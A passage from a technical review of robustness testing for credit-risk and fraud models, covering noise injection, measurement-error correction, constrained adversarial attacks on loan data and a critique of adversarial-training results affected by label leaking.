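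The most thorough recent comparison, *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 correction methods on 1,500 simulated data sets. The analysts who wrote the corrections did not know the true curves. One fifth of the simulated people had the outcome, close to the default rate in the Taiwan data. Measurement error generally made curved relationships look flatter and straighter. The most accurate method overall was a version of SIMEX that extrapolates the estimated risk separately at each value of the input, though no method was best in every case.

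Only one input in that study contained errors, however, whereas most loan tables have several error-prone inputs. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports that very little work has been done on using SIMEX with such data, where the analyst may also have to reproduce the correlations between the inputs' errors.

If new applicants' incomes will contain the same errors as past ones, the diluted coefficient of 0.24 gives better predictions than the corrected 0.30. The correction is more useful for deciding which inputs to measure better. In this example, exact incomes would raise the share of variation explained from 7.2% to 9.0%, which the lender can weigh against the cost of checking payslips.

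### Injected errors in loan data

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) refitted several common types of model on corrupted versions of a public table of 28,637 loans. It altered 30% or 50% of the rows in the training data only, and tested every model on clean loans. The noise consisted of values drawn uniformly from a column's whole range, in one input at a time, so it was much cruder than the small changes discussed so far. Other runs swapped labels, duplicated rows, deleted values or inserted outliers.

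The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted defaulters who actually defaulted with the share of defaulters the model identified. The noise columns below show averages over the inputs.

| Model | Clean | Noise, 30% | Noise, 50% | Swapped labels, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.907 | 0.882 | 0.558 |
| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.647 | 0.551 |
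| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.474 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.416 | 0.403 | 0.351 | 0.004 |
| Decision tree | 0.371 | 0.475 | 0.362 | 0.366 |

Naive Bayes (a simple model that treats the inputs as independent) had the largest drop in performance from the clean run at 50% noise, followed by the neural network. Some models did worse when only income was noisy. Replacing half the incomes reduced the decision tree's score to 0.005 and the neural network's to 0.520. Every model also did worse when labels were swapped.

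The improvements are hard to believe. Maurino suggests that mild damage may act as regularisation, which is possible for noise. But logistic regression also rose from 0.795 to 0.955 when 30% of the rows were duplicates, which contain no new information, so something other than the damage probably differed between the clean run and the rest. Comparing 30% with 50% noise avoids the suspect clean run. Between those two levels, eight of the nine models with reported results got worse, and the decision tree lost the most (0.114).

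### Columns of pure noise

Noise can also serve as a benchmark for selecting inputs. *Enhanced Credit Risk Acquisition Scoring via Noise-Augmented Feature Selection* (Ganguly, 2025) describes how the financial company Revolut added 50 columns of random numbers to about 6,000 credit-bureau inputs and fitted boosted trees to all of them. Boosted trees always fit some chance patterns in random columns, so even these columns receive some importance. Ganguly measured importance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. Dropping every real input that scored no higher than the best random column left fewer than 200 inputs.

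On loans made after the training period, XGBoost had a Gini of 0.639 with these inputs and 0.636 with a similar number chosen by recursive elimination, which repeatedly refits the model and drops the weakest. The gain is small, but the selection took 5.5 minutes instead of 23.

Fifty random columns are few for a table this wide. A useless input has a one in 51 chance of beating all of them if it behaves just like a random column. If 5,800 of the inputs were useless, about 114 would pass by luck, more than half of those kept. With 1,000 random columns, about six would pass. The true number is uncertain, because real columns don't behave exactly like random ones. A column of random numbers gives a tree thousands of places to split, while a bankruptcy flag gives it one, so the benchmark may be too strict for flags. Ganguly proposes matching the noise to each type of column in future work.

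The method finds irrelevant inputs, not fragile ones. Two nearly equal bill amounts whose difference predicts default could both pass easily, and so could a leaked input.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested how well TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, performs when the data include useless columns. TabPFN needs no refitting, so they changed the labelled rows supplied to it. On artificial tables with two useful columns and six random ones, the AUC was 0.974, and it stayed high as they widened the tables to 512 columns.

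They then replaced up to 128 of the random columns with non-linear transformations of the two useful inputs. AUC again stayed steady, but the model began to use the substitutes. With eight substitutes in the data, one of the original inputs was no longer among the two most important. A lender monitoring only AUC would have missed this change. If the original input were an audited record and the substitute a figure on the application form, the model would have become easier to manipulate with no loss of accuracy.

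AUC also held when Hu and Ghelichi flipped 35% of the labels at random. This is only limited reassurance, because flipping labels pulls every probability towards one half but preserves their order, which is all that AUC measures. A model that learned the flipped data perfectly would give a borrower with a true risk of 5% a predicted risk of 36.5%, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.18 would refuse everyone. The experiments also did not add errors to the useful inputs, so they provide little evidence about the kind of fragility that training-time noise is used to test.

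### Does noise erase sound signals?

Noise blurs every fine-grained pattern, including the correct ones. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that adding noise throughout a neural network penalises rapidly rising and falling responses most heavily. For a bachelor's thesis, *Deep Learning versus Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Timmer (2023) generated outcomes from random decision trees, so the sharp steps in the data were real. Even small noise in the inputs reduced accuracy. CatBoost was clearly the best model on nearly clean data, but its lead shrank as the noise grew.

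Suppose 15% of clients just under their credit limit default, compared with 35% of those just over it, and the card issuer knows each balance exactly. If a tester adds noise to the balances with a standard deviation of 5% of the limit and refits the model, it will predict a default risk of about 22% for a client at 98% of the limit and about 28% for one at 102%. The refitted model is less accurate, even though the original jump in risk at the limit was real and did not depend on a fragile input.

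The objection therefore holds when the same amount of noise is added to every column. The tester should set the amount separately for each input, using audits or repeated records, and add none to exact records. Past errors don't call for added noise either, because the training data already contain them and the model has adjusted to them. Extra noise is a sensible fix only where the lender expects future values to be less reliable than past ones, for instance because applicants have learned which answers help their applications.

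Rare flags need a different kind of noise. Wager and colleagues studied *dropout* noise, which randomly sets values to zero and scales up the rest so that the average stays the same. Dropout can't change a flag that is already zero, so only the few borrowers who have the flag add to the penalty on its coefficient. Their simulation put all the useful information into 50 inputs that were each active 4% of the time, and added 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. On test rows with at least one useful input active, logistic regression was right 73% of the time with dropout and 66% with ridge. A lender could apply dropout to a bankruptcy flag, as long as it codes "no bankruptcy" as zero and doesn't standardise the column first.

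## Which changes to a loan application are realistic enough to test?

Errors in loan data vary in relative size from column to column, so adding noise of the same relative size to every column is easy but unrealistic. A 5% budget lets an applicant's age, which the lender can read from an identity document, change by the same percentage as the income she types into a form. It also changes the interest rate, which the lender sets itself, and inputs that the lender's software computes from other inputs, so the figures in a row no longer agree.

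The simplest improvement is to set a separate limit on how much each input can change. For a Lending Club loan, a tester might allow no change in the interest rate, a typing error in the loan amount and an overstatement of income by 10% or more. The debt-to-income ratio needs no limit of its own because it is calculated from income and debts.

### One false income, two changed inputs

When the applicant in the earlier examples reported an income of $64,000 instead of $58,000, her debt ratio also fell. The table shows what the invented model from the start of the report predicts if a tester changes income and debt ratio separately or together.

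| Change | Income | Debt ratio | Monthly debt this implies | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $58,000 | 18.6% | $900 | 0.192 |
| Income alone | $64,000 | 18.6% | $993 | 0.178 |
| Ratio alone | $58,000 | 16.9% | $816 | 0.179 |
| Both, as on a real form | $64,000 | 16.9% | $900 | 0.166 |

Each separate change shows only about half of the true effect. Raising income alone also implies that the borrower pays $993 a month on debt. The row is then impossible if the table has a monthly debt column that still contains $900. Without that column the row is possible, but the prediction is for someone with larger debts, so the tester learns little about the effect of a false income. The tester should therefore change the figure on the form and recompute every input that depends on it.

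### Rules that link inputs

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build such rules into an automated search for damaging changes. The rules fix some inputs, set upper and lower bounds, require some inputs to be whole numbers or valid categories, and link inputs to one another. For LCLD, a table of Lending Club loans, the rules require, for example, a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts.

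A search that follows the model's slopes can't use a yes-or-no rule, so they turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when a row obeys it. For the rule above,

penalty = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A row with a 48-month term and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 14, because the term is 12 months from the nearest allowed value (36 or 60) and there are 2 more open accounts than total accounts. The search changes the row step by step to increase the model's error while keeping the penalty low. If the row moves too far from the original, the search pulls it back. It also recomputes any input that a rule sets equal to a formula. A monthly instalment would be such an input. On a $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month, it is $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60, so the instalment has to change when the term does.

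The researchers tested five neural networks on the LCLD loans that a lender should refuse. They counted an attack as a failure if the altered row broke a rule. The table compares their search with an earlier one that also used rules.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, earlier search | Accuracy, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% |
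| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |

A tester who used only the earlier search would have concluded that all five networks were perfectly robust. The new search also missed attacks. It found none that succeeded on a table of internet traffic with 360 rules, so Simonetto and colleagues combined it with a slower search that evolves a population of altered rows. In one setting, the combination lowered accuracy by 96.1 percentage points more than the new search alone. When a search finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the rules may have made the search too hard. Trying several kinds of search helps to tell which. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), which introduced the combined attack, covered ten scenarios across three models and three data sets.

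These rules exclude only impossible rows. An altered row can obey all of them and still be implausible, because the applicant would have to do something she can't afford or that isn't worth the trouble.

### Changes to the underlying records

Recomputing a debt ratio takes one division, but some inputs summarise many records and are harder to recompute. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud. The study used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent, so its results concern fraud and not loans. The model used about 250 computed inputs, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours.

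If a tester raises a 24-hour count of payments from 5 to 12, seven other payments must have moved into that window. Each of them also counts towards other totals, which would have to change. Melo and colleagues therefore altered only what a fraudster controls (the payment's amount and time, the card, the location and the network connection) and then updated the computed inputs. Some inputs can be updated exactly. For example, if a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200 and the latest falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Recounting payments after a change of time would have been too slow, so they estimated the affected inputs, using hourly averages for busy merchants and fitted models for small groups such as the payments on one card. They dropped the inputs they could not estimate well, which did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

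To limit the changes, Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost on a scale that adds up to 100. The costs are 3 for hiding the network connection, 4 for faking the location, up to 18 for shifting the time, up to 26 for changing the amount, 33 for replacing the card number and 49 for switching to an entirely different card. They describe these costs as illustrative. Randomly chosen changes fooled the model in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the total cost allowed, and were much more successful once that total was high enough to include a new card.

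Inputs that a lender calculates from bank statements can also change together. An applicant who deletes one overdraft from a statement changes her lowest balance, average balance and number of overdrafts, so a tester should edit the statement rather than the three columns.

### Costs and gains in dollars

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that, for tabular data, the cost of a change often matters more than whether anyone would notice it. One of their three data sets, HomeCredit, contains about 300,000 applications for home loans. They used 33 inputs, assumed an applicant could change 28 of them, and estimated what each change would cost.

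| Input | Assumed cost of a change |
|---|---|
| Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Ownership of a car or home, type of job | $100 |
| Education, family status | $1,000 |

The costs of changing each input add up. If each input had a separate limit instead, an applicant could change all 28 as easily as one. The search repeatedly makes the change that improves the applicant's prediction most per dollar. It uses only the model's predictions, so it also works on boosted trees.

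The budget can be a fixed sum, or it can depend on what the applicant stands to gain. In the second case, an attack counts only if

gain − cost ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit that would make it worthwhile. Kireev and colleagues set the gain equal to the loan amount. The average successful attack on HomeCredit then made a profit of $400,000 to $600,000. Nearly all of this is the loan itself, which is pure profit only to someone who never intends to repay. An honest applicant who exaggerates to get approved gains much less.

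The prices assigned to changes can matter as much as the method used to search for them. In this test, an applicant can spend $100 to transfer a car into her name temporarily or to raise her income by $100. But if nobody checks the form, overstating her income by $10,000 costs nothing. If the lender asks for payslips, a forged one probably costs about the same whatever income it shows. The researchers acknowledge that their defences depend on good estimates of costs, budgets and gains. They also treated the changeable inputs as independent, so raising an applicant's income in the test would not lower her debt ratio.

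One of their comparisons needs no prices. They set every changeable input to zero in both training and testing, which leaves a model that no applicant can manipulate in the ways they considered. On HomeCredit, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.556, where guessing gives 0.501, so about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing came from inputs they assumed applicants could change. On a card-fraud dataset, accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.685, a loss of only about a quarter of the advantage. A lender can run this comparison in an afternoon, before anyone designs an attack, to see how much of its model's accuracy depends on inputs that applicants could change.

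### What a loan officer would check

If people review applications, a manipulator will prefer changes that they are unlikely to look into. Ballet and colleagues estimated the reviewers' attention from each column's correlation with the outcome. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separate the two, because an input can matter a great deal to the model and still escape a reviewer. They multiply the change in each input by a weight:

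weight = α + βv if staff check the input

weight = β(1 − v) if they don't

Here v is the input's importance to the model, from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants that the tester chooses. If both are 0.5, an input with an importance of 0.8 has a weight of 0.9 if staff check it and 0.1 if they don't. The search therefore favours important inputs that nobody checks.

They tested this on German Credit, a public table of 1,000 loan applications. Their paper is about fraud, so they treated the 300 rejected applications as fraudulent, although these were only poor credit risks. They assumed that staff check ten of the 20 inputs and that an applicant can't change four, including age and credit history. Their boosted-tree model correctly refused 82 test applications, and they tried to reverse these refusals with three standard attacks. The table shows how many checked inputs each attack changed in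 total.

| Attack | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance | Weighted distance, four inputs locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

All three attacks reversed every refusal under all three conditions. The weights cut the Boundary attack's changes to checked inputs from about seven per application to fewer than three, but had much less effect on ZOO, which already changed few inputs. In one case, ZOO lowered the predicted risk from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account. A lender that holds the account could compare that entry with its own records.

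The attack software initially used the wrong cut-off. It stopped as soon as the predicted risk fell below 0.5, but the model's actual cut-off was 0.192, and no attack succeeded until Cartella and colleagues corrected the setting. They also sent 44 altered transactions to an unnamed working fraud-detection system, which automatically accepted six (13.6%). This is better evidence of a practical threat than the German Credit results, for which nobody asked loan officers what they check, but it again concerns fraud rather than credit default.

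### Measuring how easily people change their behaviour

All the costs so far come from the judgement of researchers or experts. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured them in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much like the apps that Kenyan lenders use to set credit limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid cash rewards instead. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan there ($4.80).

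They first offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as three shillings for each text sent in the evening, and measured the response. Their model assumes that moving a behaviour from its natural level x₀ to x costs a person ½c(x − x₀)². If each unit earns a reward of β, the person's best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c

The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives c, in cents, as 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore produce about 29 extra texts sent a week, two extra calls made and one extra call received.

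The researchers then chose the coefficients that would predict best after people had responded to them. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the model's constant term could absorb the change and nothing would be lost. The damage comes from differences in people's ability to manipulate, which make equally good borrowers look different. For a single standardised behaviour, suppose this ability has a standard deviation of s and is unrelated to the natural behaviour. The part of the average squared error that depends on the coefficient β is then

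(b − β)² + s²β⁴/c²

where b is the best coefficient without manipulation. The second term is a penalty on large coefficients, like those of ridge and lasso, but it is heavier for behaviours that are cheap to change.

In a simple example, two uncorrelated inputs have coefficients of 0.50 and 0.40, and s is 1. The first is easy to manipulate (c = 0.7) and the second is hard (c = 70). Accounting for manipulation changes the best coefficients to 0.34 and 0.40. A lasso strong enough to shrink the first to 0.34 would also shrink the second to 0.24, and a stronger one would remove the second, leaving only the input that is easy to manipulate. The bankruptcy flag in the earlier example had the same problem.

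In the main stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Showing some of them the formula reduced the performance of ordinary lasso models by 23%, compared with 9.3% for models that allowed for manipulation. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The models predicted traits such as income and intelligence, and the experiment did not measure default.

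Few lenders could run an experiment like this, so the appendix also reports results using costs from a survey of hypothetical questions. When the formula for predicting income is public, the estimated error is $3.88 with lasso, $3.64 with survey costs and $3.59 with experimental costs. Survey costs therefore gave most of the improvement over lasso that experimental costs did, although these figures come from the researchers' model of behaviour, not from observed responses. The three methods hardly differed in predicting intelligence.

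### Borrowers unlike any in the data

Changing correlated inputs separately can also create borrowers unlike any the model was trained on. Predicting for them is *extrapolation*, and those predictions may never matter in practice. In the earlier example of two similar card bills, each bill had a standard deviation of $2,000, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of only $400. If the bills follow bell curves, only about 0.3% of clients have a gap of more than $1,200.

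One common way to measure an input's importance is to shuffle its column, giving each client someone else's value. Shuffling last month's bills raises the standard deviation of the gap to about $2,800 and leaves two-thirds of the altered rows with a gap of more than $1,200. The training data contain almost no clients with gaps this large. Logistic regression extends its straight line to such clients, boosted trees reuse the values of their outermost leaves, and a neural network may do neither. A model can therefore look fragile in this test only because of its predictions for unrealistic clients.

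Small independent errors produce far fewer unrealistic rows than large ones. Noise of 5%, or $100 on each bill, adds a typical error of $141 to the gap between two bills, so most rows still look like real clients. At 50%, the typical error is $1,414. A tester can find unrealistic rows by comparing the gaps in the altered table with those in the original, and can report results separately for rows outside the usual range. Correlated noise keeps more rows within that range.

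Some rows outside the range are still worth testing. If a clerk drops a zero from last month's $5,000 bill, the client's record will show a gap of about $4,500, and the model will score the row like any other. Correlated noise will almost never produce that row, so the tester has to add it by hand.

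## What does training against worst-case changes reveal?

Once a lender has decided which changes to an application are realistic, it can train a second model to withstand the worst of them and compare it with the first. This is adversarial training, the method used earlier on photographs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on past borrowers, while adversarial training minimises the average loss after the most damaging allowed change to each borrower's row:

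min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, L the loss, y the label and Δ the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum represents an opponent who knows the model, and the outer minimum represents a lender who chooses the model knowing that the opponent will respond.

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has the exact formula given earlier, with ε‖w‖₁ inside the logarithm. A neural network has no such formula, so training relies on a search that follows the slopes of the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

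x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

If the loss for a defaulter rises with stated income and falls with card balance, FGSM adds ε to income and subtracts ε from the balance, however steep the two slopes are. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the slopes after each one and moving any input that passes its limit back to that limit. PGD is slower, but it finds more damaging changes when the slopes change with the inputs.

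Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe a typical training procedure for image networks. They replaced 16 of the 32 photographs in each batch with altered versions. They computed the alterations using the network's current weights, so the alterations changed as the network learned. Training with one fixed size of alteration, ε, protected the network only against changes of that size, so they drew a new ε at random for each photograph.

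### Random noise and worst-case changes

Worst-case changes can shift a model's output more than random errors of the same size, because random errors in different inputs partly cancel. Suppose a linear model has coefficients w and every input moves by exactly ε. If a coin toss decides each direction, the typical shift in the weighted sum is ε√(Σ wⱼ²). In the worst case, every move pushes the sum in the same direction, and the shift is ε Σ |wⱼ|. When all the coefficients are the same size, the worst-case shift is √d times the typical one, where d is the number of inputs.

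In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the worst-case change added 1 to the weighted sum, which raised the predicted probability from 0.18 to 0.37. If the coefficients are all equal in size, random changes of the same size typically add or subtract only 0.1, which would raise the probability to 0.195 or lower it to 0.166. Fewer than one random draw in three million would raise the sum by at least half as much as the worst-case change.

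The ratio is smaller when few inputs matter. In the two-bill model, with coefficients of +5 and −4, it is 9/6.4, or about 1.4, so a noise test would come close to finding the worst case. If an applicant can change just four inputs, the ratio is at most 2. Photographs like those Kurakin and colleagues used have over 250,000 pixel values each, so the ratio for them can exceed 500.

This may be why training on random noise did not help their network. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 36.7% of photographs altered by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Two versions trained on random noise scored 32.7% and 31.8%, and the best adversarially trained versions scored about 72%. The difference is probably smaller on credit data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that training with noise gave a credit model some protection, but consistently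 less than adversarial training did. It gives no figures for this comparison. The paper also lists penalties on steep slopes among its defences, but gives no results for them.

### Comparing the two models

A tester compares the ordinary and adversarially trained models' AUC on unaltered loans, their AUC on altered loans, and how much they rely on each input. Suppose a lender uses stated income and its own record of past payments to predict how much of a loan a borrower will repay. All three variables are standardised, and the two inputs are uncorrelated. Applicants can misstate income by up to 0.2 standard deviations but can't change the payment record. The table compares three linear models, assuming normally distributed prediction errors.

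| Model | Income coefficient | Payment record coefficient | Variation explained, exact incomes | Variation explained, worst-case incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Without income | 0 | 0.30 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Under worst-case changes, the ordinary model does no better than one without income, so income is a fragile input in that model. Income is still worth keeping, because the adversarially trained model relies on it half as much and does better than the model without income even when every figure is wrong in the worst way. Whether the adversarially trained model is a better choice than the ordinary one depends on how often applicants misstate their income, because it does 2.2 percentage points worse when they report it correctly.

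With neural networks, the tester would shift income by a fixed amount in both models and compare how far the predictions move. When several inputs can change, it also helps to retrain with only one allowed to change at a time. If accuracy on unaltered loans falls sharply when only income can change, income contains information that the model can't get from the other inputs.

### The Lending Club experiment

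Niewzwaag and colleagues ran the most detailed test of adversarial training on loan data, using the subset of 396,030 Lending Club loans described at the start. They used three models: a logistic regression, a plain neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each input in light of the others. They trained one ordinary version of each model and five adversarial versions, for which they altered 20% of the training rows.

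Four training sets each used one kind of change, and a fifth mixed all four. FGSM and PGD pushed defaulters' applications towards "fully paid", changing each input by at most a tenth of its range. DeepFool searched for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Salt-and-pepper noise set a tenth of the values to their column's minimum or maximum, and swapped some categories for others.

Only the six inputs listed earlier as open to manipulation could change, and the slope-based attacks used the four numerical ones, leaving out the loan's purpose and the postcode. A tenth of an input's range can still be a large change. If the highest income left after removing outliers was $250,000, an applicant could overstate her income by about $25,000, a third of the average income.

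The table shows the transformer's AUC. FGSM and PGD gave the same results to three decimal places, so they share a column.

| Training data | Unaltered test | FGSM or PGD test | DeepFool test | Salt-and-pepper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
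| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all four | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The other two models followed the same pattern. Under FGSM, the ordinary logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and the plain network's fell from 0.901 to 0.873. After training with FGSM, their AUCs on the altered loans were 0.947 and 0.952.

Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that adversarial training greatly improves robustness to the attack used in training and to similar ones, but does little against salt-and-pepper noise. They recommend mixed training for lenders that don't know which attack to expect.

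### Why 0.980 is not evidence of robustness

The FGSM-trained transformer scored much higher on the altered loans than on the originals, with an AUC of 0.980 against 0.901. An attack is supposed to make loans harder to classify, and Kurakin and colleagues point out that a successful one should never make them easier. The higher score on altered data therefore suggests a fault in the test.

The FGSM-trained transformer identified 68.4% of defaulters from their unaltered applications and 94.4% after FGSM made changes meant to make them look safer. FGSM altered only defaulters' applications, in both training and testing, so the alteration itself marked an applicant as a defaulter. Repaid loans were the same in both tests, and the model correctly classified 88.6% of them each time.

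A small shift can make an uninformative input predict default. Suppose an input has the same normal distribution for defaulters and repayers, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack lowers it by 0.1 for defaulters only, their average falls two standard deviations below that of repayers. A model that treated low values as risky would then have an AUC of 0.92 from this input alone.

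Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation. They write that FGSM and PGD shift the changeable inputs by a fixed amount, and that the adversarially trained model learns to recognise this shift, which makes altered defaulters easier to separate. They still count the result as a gain in robustness. That would be true only if, among real applicants, future defaulters misstated their figures in this uniform way and those who later repaid did not. Many applicants who will repay also worry about being refused, so they have the same reason to exaggerate.

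Another problem is that the FGSM attack can't have been aimed at the FGSM-trained logistic regression. That model identified 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered loans and 86.8% on FGSM-altered ones, but an attack that uses a linear model's own coefficients lowers every defaulter's predicted risk, so it can't increase the number of defaulters the model identifies. Most likely, the researchers built the altered loans once, against the ordinary model, and reused them. An applicant who knew the FGSM-trained model would change different figures, or change the same ones in the other direction.

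The DeepFool results seem to have the same fault. Niewzwaag and colleagues regard the improvement there as genuine because DeepFool makes minimal changes with no fixed size. But the FGSM-trained logistic regression also identified more defaulters under DeepFool (74.5%) than on unaltered loans.

The salt-and-pepper results are more believable because this noise affects both classes and doesn't depend on the label. Training with it modestly raised the transformer's AUC under the same noise, from 0.864 to 0.879. Training with FGSM lowered that AUC slightly, to 0.858.

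Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another American online lender. The plain network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM. After FGSM training, it was 0.811 on altered loans and 0.705 on unaltered ones. An AUC so much higher on altered loans suggests that this test has the same fault as the first, although the researchers take the results as a sign that their findings hold more generally.

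### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had described a similar effect ten years earlier and named it *label leaking*. Their image network, trained and tested with FGSM, correctly classified 76.6% of ordinary photographs and up to 88.7% of altered ones. FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to push each pixel, and they believe that one such step is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise, and so to infer the label. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps, presumably because the changes were then more varied.

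In the Lending Club study, PGD took 40 steps and FGSM took one, but their scores were identical. Only four numerical inputs could change. If risk only rises or only falls as each one increases, 40 small steps end in the same place as one large step, with every input at its limit. The identical scores suggest that this happened.

Generating attacks without the true labels may not fully prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking in this case too, and argues that it can always occur in networks trained on one-step attacks.

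Every applicant wants approval, so the simplest remedy for a credit model is to alter each application in the direction that lowers predicted risk, recomputing the changes for each model tested. AUC is then a poor measure, because in a linear model the attack lowers everyone's weighted sum equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. A better measure is the number of future defaulters whose predicted risk now falls below the lender's cut-off.

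A network trained on one-step attacks can also seem almost fully protected when tested only on the attack used in training, yet fail against a many-step attack. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, an image network trained on one type of one-step attack correctly classified 73.9% of photographs altered in that way. A many-step attack of the same size reduced this to 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% for an ordinary network.

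### Results from stronger attacks

*TabularBench* (2024) avoids the main fault in the Lending Club experiment by attacking only defaulted loans that the model already identifies. *Recall*, the share of defaulted loans identified, therefore can't be higher under attack than without it. The paper tests the same five types of neural network on LCLD, the larger Lending Club table used in the previous section, which has about 1.2 million loans. It attacks them with the combined search described there.

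| Network | AUC, ordinary | AUC, adversarially trained | Recall before and after attack, ordinary | Recall before and after attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.717 | 0.711 | 69.5%, 7.9% | 73.9%, 70.3% |
| RLN | 0.719 | 0.716 | 68.3%, 0.0% | 69.5%, 63.0% |
| VIME | 0.714 | 0.713 | 67.0%, 2.4% | 65.5%, 10.4% |
| STG | 0.709 | 0.679 | 66.4%, 53.6% | 15.6%, 12.1% |
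| TabNet | 0.722 | 0.656 | 67.4%, 0.4% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

For TabTransformer and RLN, adversarial training removed most of the weakness and hardly affected AUC on unaltered loans. This is much better evidence of robustness than the 0.980. VIME improved only slightly. STG and TabNet got worse in every respect, and TabNet no longer identified any defaulters. A poor result after adversarial training can therefore mean that the training failed rather than that the data lack robust patterns.

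Recall can also improve just because a model refuses more people. When the researchers added synthetic loans to STG's adversarial training, its recall was 82.0% before the attack and 81.2% after it. But this model labelled about 63% of applicants as defaulters, compared with 42% for the ordinary version, when only 20% defaulted. A fairer comparison would set each model's cut-off so that both refuse the same share of applicants.

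The AUCs in *TabularBench* are also a reason to question the data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used. None of the ordinary models in *TabularBench*, including XGBoost, scored above 0.723 on Lending Club loans, while all three of Niewzwaag and colleagues' models scored about 0.90. *TabularBench* warns that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome. Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the postcode as an input, so that column is worth checking, and refitting the models without it would be quick.

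### Foundation models and other credit models

Tabular foundation models are also easy to attack. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them on LCLD with the same combined search. TabPFN's recall fell from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%. XGBoost's recall also fell, from 67.9% to 10.3%, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

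These models learn from the labelled rows supplied to them, so a lender can train them adversarially in two ways. It can adjust the model's weights, as with any network, or leave the weights unchanged and replace some labelled rows with altered versions that keep their correct labels. Adjusting the weights raised TabPFN's recall under attack from 9.0% to 12.0%, while replacing rows raised it to 41.2%. For TabICL, the figures were 20.4% and 39.6%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that replacing rows works better because the models rely more on the supplied rows than on their weights on a new task.

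TabPFN's recall again depended on the attack used to test it. With replacement rows built using a weaker, slope-based attack, its recall was 42.0% under that attack but only 14.7% under the combined search.

A model can score better under attack without becoming less sensitive. Baviskar trained a small neural network on an unnamed credit data set, allowing input changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations. PGD lowered the ordinary model's AUC from 0.735 to about 0.658. Adversarial training raised both figures, to 0.743 and 0.666, but the attack still lowered AUC by 0.077. The training seems to have acted mainly as ordinary regularisation, making the model slightly better with or without the attack. It did bring the predicted probabilities under attack closer to actual default rates, reducing the average gap from about 0.08 to 0.03.

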